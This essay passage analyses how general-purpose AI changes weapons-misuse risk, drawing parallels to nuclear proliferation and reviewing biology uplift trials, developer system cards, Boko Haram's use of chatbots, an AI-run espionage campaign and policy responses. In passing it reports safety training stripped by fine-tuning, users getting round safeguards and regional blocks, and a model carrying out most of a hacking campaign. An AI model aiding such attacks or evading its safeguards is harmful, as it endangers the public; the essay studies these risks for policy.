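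Someone could also steal a hosted model's weights and run it outside the developer's control. Khan left the Netherlands with knowledge of centrifuge designs, but Pakistan still needed years to build a working plant. The thief would have a finished model and could use it as soon as he had enough chips to run it.

Klyman and Piliero doubt that hosting a model offers much protection, even if its weights are never stolen. They point out that users can cheaply remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data, and conclude that even companies that keep their models closed can give governments few assurances. This is too pessimistic about hosted models. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model in private, but the user of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service, and the provider can inspect the data or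 withdraw the service.

The use of open-weight models can sometimes still be supervised. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from cloud companies, which could in principle check what their customers are running. That would restore some of the restraint the developer gave up by releasing the weights. But Sastry and colleagues warn that customers may prefer the companies least able to monitor them. This restraint also weakens as smaller models improve, because people can run them on home computers without a cloud company.

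Hosting does least to restrain the governments with the strongest AI industries. Taiwan had to listen to its supplier because it could not make its own fuel. The United States and China can train leading models at home, so neither needs to send its military questions to a foreign company that might refuse to answer them.

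## Has the spread of general-purpose AI raised the risk of weapons misuse so far?

General-purpose AI has probably made cyberattacks easier to carry out. Its effect on biological weapons is still uncertain, and there is little sign that it has brought any country closer to a nuclear weapon. People often confuse three kinds of evidence about these risks. Test scores measure what a model can do. Experiments that compare people with and without a model measure uplift, which is how much the model helps them. Reports of attacks and closed accounts are evidence of what people have used models for.

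A model's high test score doesn't guarantee much uplift, because users may not know what to ask or may be unable to act on the answer. Uplift also doesn't necessarily lead to attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim suggests first asking why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the skills for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a powerful model could supply those skills.

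### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, and novices using models scored 28%.

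*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments were given eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, sometimes with mid-2025 models and sometimes with only the internet. They were about four times as accurate with the models (ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). About nine in ten reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

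This is good evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, though the groups were small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming ones. The novices' win over the experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

### A trial in a real laboratory

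Making a virus also takes manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help with that work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

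Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The main test was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them.

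This is a null result, but as with the studies of power reactors, there were too few successes to conclude much. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. The tasks proved much harder than that, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

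The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence as a whole was 1.32, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% without AI to 8.7% with it. People with AI had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

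Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, which surprised people because experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also values the trial for establishing how novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Five novices finished the core work with only the internet for help, although someone else had supplied the laboratory and the ingredients.

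### Newer models and better-trained users

Both experiments used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain why novices gained so much on a computer and so little in the lab. Manual skill is probably part of the explanation. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells helps more than reading about it.

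Another problem was that the models often gave wrong advice, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The trial's data fit this, since people with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. How long the result will hold depends on why novices failed. A better chatbot will help them only a little if they lacked manual skill, but if the chatbot gave them the wrong DNA sequence, a more accurate model could remove the obstacle within a year.

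Models have changed a great deal since then. Four new leading models came out while the trial was still running, according to METR's article, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial of 2026 models. Users may also get better at working with models. In the trial, 40% of participants who had models never uploaded a picture of their work, and four hours of training may not have been enough to teach them to use the models well.

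The trial also doesn't show how much models help trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while scientists from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Either kind of help could matter more than help for beginners, since a group like Aum Shinrikyo already has trained scientists. METR's author thinks studies of experts are feasible, but expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the task is to make something new.

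### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, which describes its tests and risks. In June 2025 OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who want to create a biological or chemical threat (Jackson, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, 2025). A month later, during the same summer as the trial, the company began treating its new ChatGPT agent as "High" (Semafor, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, 2025).

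Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model will help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose skills are needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". The same model with stronger safeguards is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.1.

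In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released the same summer, would give limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

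These warnings and the trial mostly concern different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. The thresholds refer to someone with basic training or to a well-funded team, while the trial tested people with almost no training. The companies are also being cautious, since to "treat" a model as dangerous means only that its developer can't rule the danger out.

Outsiders can only partly check the companies' judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the published evidence behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and notes that it depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate the danger, since a finding of danger can bring restrictions and reduce sales but also advertises the model's capabilities. The system cards are reasonable evidence that the leading models now contain enough knowledge to help a trained person with a known weapon,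 but much weaker evidence of how many more people would succeed.

### Scientists, militants and blocked accounts

No AI-assisted biological attack had occurred when Transformer's article appeared in early 2026. This is reassuring about the past, but biological attacks are so rare that the absence of one would be unsurprising even if AI had doubled the risk.

Some evidence short of an attack suggests interest in using AI for weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a report in which the company counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. In five cases it examined closely, working scientists had got round its regional blocks or disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm. Some work on dangerous viruses is legitimate, and scientists in a blocked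 country have an innocent reason to hide their location. The company observed that biology's good uses can give bad actors "plausible deniability", much as a nuclear power programme gives cover for an enrichment plant.

Some of these requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr. If so, the people to worry about already have laboratories and training, and a trial of beginners is a poor guide to how much AI helps them. The same article quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, who thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk and is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data. Other experts are more alarmed. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety thinks a large biological attack is possible within a year.

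The best evidence that a violent group has used these models for weapons concerns explosives. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a July study from the University of Cambridge, which found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several ordinary commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek, for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. This shows that the companies' rules against terrorism don't always work, but it doesn't establish how much the group gained, because Boko Haram had been making bombs for more than a decade before these models existed.

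### Cyberattacks

Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can carry out many of the steps itself. This makes its knowledge of hacking much easier to put into practice than its knowledge of biology, where the work includes physical tasks such as keeping cells alive.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the models it tested completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Newer models have gone well beyond that level. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards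 considerably before the release. Anthropic's card from the same month described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The model also made mistakes, and some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work.

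Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone else to check these claims. If the account is right, AI saved the attackers a great deal of labour, which would let them attack more targets with the same number of people. It may not have let them do anything new, since a group backed by a large state can hire skilled hackers. Anthropic also claims in its latest report that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. If so, many more people could carry out attacks that used to need government backing.

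The evidence that risk has risen is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where both test scores and a documented campaign support it. The size of the rise is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened anyway and because defenders have much the same tools.

### How long before anyone can download it

Anthropic was able to discover the espionage campaign and close the accounts because the attackers used a hosted model. That protection will end once an open-weight model can do the same work.

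The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. It had also estimated that models small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card catch up within about a year. Both estimates are averages over general tests, and the lag could be longer for virology if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data.

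Research on uplift takes longer than that. The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. If the three-month estimate is right, anyone could download models of about the same general ability as those tested before the results were public. METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year, so that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if the results are bad. He accepts that this works only for releases that a company can reverse, which rules out published weights.

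The same calculation applies to the precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in mid-2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons. Even if open-weight models lagged by a year, ones of similar general ability would have been available by the summer of 2026. General test scores don't show whether these models are equally useful for making weapons.

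### Civil models in military work

Governments have also used models built for the civilian market for military purposes. Most of this use is lawful, so it isn't misuse, but it is relevant to whether a peaceful technology makes the use of weapons more likely.

OpenAI's rules banned all military use of its models until January 2024. In June 2025 it accepted a $200 million contract from the US Department of Defense, one day before it published its warning about bioweapons, as Jackson points out. In July the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department paid the companies to adapt their civilian products to its needs.

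The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the "AI-first" strategy that the US Defense Department adopted in January 2026, which aims to speed up the military use of AI and treats it as a race. The next month, the department and Anthropic disputed the limits in the company's contract. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work,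 which it said included similar limits.

The dispute tests whether an AI supplier can restrain a government, as suppliers of reactor fuel sometimes have. The Pentagon had several other companies to choose from, and the US government could punish the one that refused. A supplier has much less power over its own government than over a foreign customer, although OpenAI's statement suggests that the dispute may have had some influence on the later terms.

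American, Israeli and Iranian forces all used AI in the war that began in February 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American and Israeli forces used it to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and allocate targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to track ships and helicopters. Much of this was probably purpose-built software rather than chatbots, so the war is better evidence about military AI in general than about the spread of general-purpose models. It also doesn't prove that AI caused more destruction. Faster targeting lets an air force hit more targets in a week, but it could also shorten a war or help pilots avoid hitting the wrong building.

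The article says it is very unlikely that any government will let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Researchers who searched more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. The article instead predicts that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war by contributing to an arms race, misleading leaders and leaving them less time to think. Civil language models contribute most to the risk of misleading leaders, because they learned largely from the open internet and can give confident but wrong answers about a war unlike any in their training data. The loss of time to think depends mainly on missiles that use AI to manoeuvre, which have little to do with chatbots.

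More than 60 specialists discussed these dangers at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026. They were fairly relaxed about AI in weapons research and maintenance but saw extreme risks in using it to advise on nuclear decisions. One speaker pointed out that slow communication can be useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to calm things down. These are informed opinions about what could go wrong, and no one has measured how far the risk of nuclear use has changed.

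### Building a bomb in secret, and finding one

AI could also affect how many countries get nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs, by advising on the design of centrifuges, reactors and bombs. But AI also helps inspectors and intelligence agencies search satellite images and spot suspicious purchases in trade records. The effect on proliferation depends on whether weapons programmes or the agencies trying to detect them improve faster.

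They explore this with a model of a race between concealment and detection. Detection starts at 50 points on an invented scale and improves in two small steps over ten years. Concealment starts at 20 and grows along a curve,

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is the number of years and g depends on how fast technology improves. While detection is well ahead, inspectors catch almost every secret programme. Once concealment is well ahead, they catch only about one in ten. If countries make 0.05 secret attempts a year between them, the expected number that escape detection over ten years is roughly

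0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − year in which concealment overtakes detection)

This shortcut gives nearly the same answers as their full calculation, so almost everything depends on when the two curves cross.

| Allison and Herzog's scenario | Concealment overtakes detection after | Undetected attempts in ten years | The same, with much better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress levels off | 6.3 years | 0.17 | almost none |
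| Capabilities double about every two years | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Capabilities double every seven months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected number of 0.40 means about a one-in-three chance that at least one secret programme goes unnoticed. If countries also become more willing to attempt one as detection gets worse, the expected number in the bottom row rises to 1.44 and the chance of at least one rises to 76%. In that case, the better detectors reduce the expected number only to 0.90.

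Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to organise the analysis, not a prediction, and its numbers should not be taken as estimates of the real risk. Its growth rates come from general technological trends, such as how often AI capabilities or computer chips double, but an AI system that gets twice as good at programming doesn't make a centrifuge plant twice as easy to hide. Even in the top row, where AI progress levels off, concealment overtakes detection within seven years, because Allison and Herzog assume that 3-D printing and similar tools keep getting better at helping countries hide.

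Montgomery doubts that AI by itself helps or hinders proliferation, and thinks states may struggle to fit new technologies into a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in everyday use, so a state will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. The comparison works for design and calculation, which need only a laptop, but not for making fissile material.

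No country is publicly known to have used a general-purpose model to get significantly closer to a nuclear weapon. A government might well keep such use secret, and would be unwise to send its questions to an American company that can read them.

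## Do AI's benefits, or limits on its civil use, change the weapons risk?

In a 2021 blog post, Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, complained that people treat "AI 4 Good" projects, which apply AI to worthy causes, as an answer to the problems of regulating AI. She asked readers to imagine nuclear power stations that were perfectly safe and clean. Governments would still have to control nuclear weapons and do everything they could to avoid nuclear war, however much electricity the stations produced. In her view, governments likewise still have to prevent bad uses of AI, and no amount of good use makes up for them.

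Her point about nuclear weapons is hard to dispute, and it holds whether power stations raise, lower or don't change the weapons risk, so long as some risk remains. She probably doesn't mean literally that good never makes up for bad, because later in the post she says she doesn't know whether AI's benefits outweigh one of its dangers. Taken literally, the statement is too strong, since most countries accept some road deaths in return for cars. Her argument works best as a point about substitutes, because electricity can't replace inspections and a country can have both.

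Bryson also argues that even good applications of AI have hazardous by-products, because organisations that use it for entertainment, education or security develop the ability to predict how people will vote, who might join a militia and who might become a whistleblower. She adds that many regimes have jailed their opponents without AI.

These by-products would help a repressive government more than a weapon-maker, but others are useful for weapons. The plutonium in a reactor's used fuel, for example, brings a weapon-maker closer to a bomb. Similarly, an AI model that can work out why a vaccine experiment failed can probably do the same for some experiments with dangerous viruses. If peaceful use has by-products like these, the claim that it has no overall effect on the weapons risk can be true only if something else about peaceful use lowers the risk by the same amount.

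### Two separate decisions

People on opposite sides can use the no-effect claim, the claim that reactors neither lead to bombs nor prevent them. If it is true, supporters of nuclear power can rightly say that giving up reactors would make nobody safer, and supporters of arms control can rightly say that the benefits of reactors are no reason to relax the controls on weapons.

In the invented case below, controls on weapons cost 100 units a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. An attack would do a million units of harm, so the expected harm is 2,000 units a year without controls and 1,000 with them. Civil use brings 200 units of benefit a year and doesn't affect the risk.

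| Invented case, units a year | Weapons controls | No weapons controls |
|---|---|---|
| Civil use | 200 − 100 − 1,000 = −900 | 200 − 2,000 = −1,800 |
| No civil use | −100 − 1,000 = −1,100 | −2,000 |

Controls are worth 900 units a year in both rows, and civil use is worth 200 in both columns. The government can therefore decide on controls without knowing what civil use is worth, and it can decide on civil use without knowing how bad an attack would be.

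This no longer works if civil use changes the risk, even slightly. Civil use is then worth having only if

benefit > change in yearly risk × harm from an attack

With these figures, civil use does more harm than good if it adds more than 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.02 percentage points, to the yearly risk. The table assumes that controls are in place and that the risk without civil use is 0.10%.

| Yearly risk with civil use | Change in expected harm | Net value of civil use |
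|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | −200 | +400 |
| 0.10% | 0 | +200 |
| 0.11% | +100 | +100 |
| 0.12% | +200 | 0 |
| 0.15% | +500 | −300 |

The decision changes when the risk reaches 0.12%, only a fifth higher than without civil use. If an attack would do a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1002%. No study of nuclear power can detect an effect that small. Miller found no significant effect, but his data are consistent with a working reactor more than tripling the yearly chance of a country starting a weapons programme, so a government can't use his finding to work out which row it is in. If it is in the top row, banning civil use would make it less safe as well as depriving it of electricity.

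In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing AI policy on sums like these. Forecasters of AI disasters can't estimate the odds from millions of past cases, as car insurers do, or calculate them from known rules, as poker players do. Their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. No one can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction would prevent, either. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

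They are right that nobody should put real numbers into the table and act on the answer. The table is still useful because it shows how much depends on a small change in risk. A government should therefore take little comfort from a study that found no large change.

The example also assumes that the burden of controls is fixed. Inspecting a uranium store hardly affects the electricity supply, but a filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks some vaccine researchers, so the lost benefits count against the filter. In the first table, controls prevent so much harm that they would still produce a net gain of 700 units a year if they eliminated the whole benefit of civil use. A filter that prevented 100 units of harm but deprived researchers of 150 units of benefit would not be worth having.

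### Civil uses that protect

Some civil uses of AI reduce the danger directly, so they are an exception to Bryson's rule that good uses don't offset bad ones. She uses AI this way, building models to try to prevent bad outcomes.

The clearest example is software repair. For years programmers have looked for flaws with automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have long been far better than people at finding flaws on a large scale, and that anyone could download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a standard part of defence. Google has since added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software.

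Whether a tool that finds software flaws makes people safer depends on who runs it first and how quickly the repairs spread. Suppose a model can find 90 of a program's 100 flaws. If the maker runs the model first and repairs all 90, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. If only half of the program's users install the repairs, the attacker can still get into the other half's machines, and may be able to use the published repairs to locate the flaws.

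Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers were well ahead for a period in the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. The history of fuzzers is also an imperfect guide to current models, because a skilled person must turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack, and the leading models can now do much of that work too.

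Protective uses in biology work at different stages. Companies that make DNA to order can lower the chance that an attack succeeds by screening customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and AI can improve that screening. Systems that spot outbreaks early let doctors and officials respond before a disease has spread far, though they don't stop anyone from making a weapon. In the invented case above, halving the harm from an attack is worth as much as halving its probability. Outbreak detection also helps against natural diseases, so the money spent on it isn't wasted if no attack ever comes.

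Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), argue that governments and other funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive. They build on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal, which people typically use to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Their model is the way governments have favoured low-emission technology over more polluting alternatives. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a much older example in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They opposed wars of aggression and tried to make them impractical by developing defensive warfare and teaching it to cities under attack.

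Suppose a dangerous capability becomes widely available in year 5, a defence is ready in year 8, and the chance of a successful attack is 1% in each unprotected year. The total risk is about 3%. If funders bring the defence forward by two years, the risk falls to 1%. Delaying the dangerous capability by two years has the same effect, so the choice between them depends on which is cheaper and more likely to work.

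It is hard to know in advance which technologies will be protective. A DNA screening system is of little use to an attacker, but a program that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a general-purpose model is even more useful to both. For tools that help both sides, developing protective technology first mostly means giving defenders access first.

### A weak link that controls helped to produce

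Miller thinks the expectation that reactors would spread nuclear weapons may partly have been a "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that believed it tried to prevent the spread. In his Belfer Center brief, he concludes that officials must stay committed to non-proliferation if they want the link between reactors and weapons to remain weak.

This limits what anyone can infer from his statistics. Suppose that countries with and without reactors start weapons programmes at the same rate, 0.25% a year, while suppliers insist on inspections and threaten to cut off fuel. Reactors might make no difference, in which case the rate would stay at 0.25% if the inspections and threats ended. Or the inspections and threats might be holding down a rate that reactors would otherwise double to 0.5%. A researcher would see the same figures either way, so they can't show whether ending the controls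 would be dangerous.

Telling them apart requires cases where the controls were weak. Miller looks at the four countries that built bombs while they had energy programmes (France, South Africa, India and Pakistan) and finds that in each case sanctions were absent, waived or ineffective. He infers that breaking the link between energy and weapons depends strongly on costly sanctions. This is some evidence that the controls matter, but he chose the four because they built bombs. A fair test would also include the countries that faced equally weak sanctions and never tried to build one.

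The opposite mistake is to assume that a control works because no misuse has occurred. If the danger was small to begin with, even a control that does nothing will have a good record. Miller specifically wants the United States to give priority to funding the International Atomic Energy Agency and US intelligence work on proliferation, because both have detected weapons programmes before.

The same caution applies to AI. Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help, but that doesn't show that filters are unnecessary, because the developers of the leading hosted models have been filtering dangerous requests. The 2025 laboratory trial is better evidence, because the researchers gave novices models without the usual filters and still found no clear benefit. But they also supplied the laboratory and the ingredients, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if governments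 stopped controlling materials.

### Restricting access

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed ways to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users in a 2025 paper. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make those models less helpful to attackers.

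Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that AI could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she doubts that governments can keep such AI out of the wrong hands for more than a few years, because once someone has built AI with a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly.

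If training a model able to help a novice make a weapon cost $1 billion today, and the cost fell by two thirds each year, it would be about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six. A government would at first need to watch a few large companies, then thousands of small ones, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking until officials have to watch anyone who owns a large field, because soil contains traces of it. She thinks chip controls are more practical when the aim is to limit how many organisations can train the most advanced models, because that always takes a great many chips.

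Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI creates its own dangers. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on restriction would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model's weights. And if developers trained models to refuse all work on software flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool while determined attackers trained their own models.

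Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay cites limits on encryption as an example of restrictions that would have backfired. The American government once feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications. It limited exports, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and much of computer security. Limiting a civil technology can therefore make people less safe, though one would not expect this of limits on DNA orders, for example.

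They concede that a short delay can help. Testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, although they think restrictions can add at most a few months. An article in Lawfare (2026) also expects that some government review of new models will be necessary. But it warns that arbitrary licensing, with unknown standards and disputed legal authority, is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. It also warns that reviewing models at release misses the dangers of models that companies use internally.

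Miller's findings only partly support restriction. They are good evidence against the claim that the nuclear record proves controls unnecessary. But the restraints he credits worked on countries that had reactors and needed foreign fuel, and he thinks that stopping a country from starting an energy programme is "no panacea", because the country may build a bomb in secret instead. This favours supplying AI on conditions over refusing to supply it, at least where the user continues to depend on the supplier.

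### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a bargain of this kind, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and together keep dangerous systems from states that refused to join. The shared benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation. States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips and large data centres, so they couldn't easily undercut it.

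Under this plan, a country receives cheap access to AI models on condition that it regulates them, and it would lose the models if it broke the agreement. Bryson is right that good uses can't replace controls, but here civil use lowers the weapons risk by giving the country a reason to keep regulating, even if the models do nothing protective.

The plan would fail if members could take the benefits and leave. O'Keefe warns that a country might abandon the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, much as a party that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps its plants and skills. The possible benefits he lists include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. Access to a hosted model is the easiest to withdraw. Chips in a member's own data centre are harder to take back, and published weights are impossible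 to take back.

American advice on chip exports is similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, recommends stricter enforcement of export controls together with better access to useful AI applications, so that fewer countries want the computing power to build their own advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage in deals with countries that lean towards neither America nor China. It also warns that excessive controls would cut American companies off from foreign markets and probably slow AI development.

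Countries that want their own industry may not see hosted access as generous. Hatz notes that clubs of technologically advanced states risk deepening global inequality, and that critics have said the same of the nuclear regime. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help design the benefits from the start. He also admits that members might be lenient with their own leading companies, and that governments may be less willing to regulate AI they build for themselves.

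His plan is the closest of the AI proposals to what Miller thinks worked for reactors, and it has the same weakness. An AI supplier might waive penalties for political reasons, as the United States did with India and Pakistan, and China is trying to build a chip industry that could supply any country the club expelled. The plan also restrains individuals only if their governments enforce the rules.

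### Building resilience

Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that limiting who has advanced AI becomes less practical as more developers build it, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. But they recommend adaptation as a complement to such limits.

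Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud, because only the criminal knows how the email will be used. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses on the points where an attacker has to buy materials or order DNA.

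Toner calls the time to prepare an "adaptation buffer", meaning the gap between when the first model gains a dangerous ability and when anyone can get a similar model. During that gap, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to help the operators of power grids and similar services strengthen their computer security, to stockpile protective equipment and to develop drugs that work against many viruses. She also favours modest delays in releasing models openly, to lengthen the gap.

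The gap has to be long enough to put the relevant defence in place. A company can repair a software flaw in days or weeks, so even three months' warning is useful. Researchers have tried for decades to develop a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, without success. Resilience is therefore a more convincing alternative to restriction in computer security than in biology, where governments would need to start building it well before any model made the danger urgent. Toner says that the gap may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

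Resilience also requires many different bodies to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which takes new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. They suspect this is one reason officials are more tempted to restrict a few AI companies. A government that lifts restrictions because resilience is better, but then fails to pay for it, is left without either form of protection.

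*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay, argues that they badly underestimate how different AI may be from earlier inventions. But it concedes that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing its own defences would be too dangerous for a country facing such a technology. People can therefore agree on protective work without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

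They disagree more about how long restrictions should last. Toner finds that, when pressed, many people who call for AI non-proliferation would settle for a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Miller's point about controls also applies to the case for resilience. The internet survived the spread of powerful tools for finding software flaws because companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software and released fixes, while the police pursued hackers. That record is evidence that defenders can keep up when somebody pays for the work, but not that they would keep up without the funding or that the present limits on AI models are useless.

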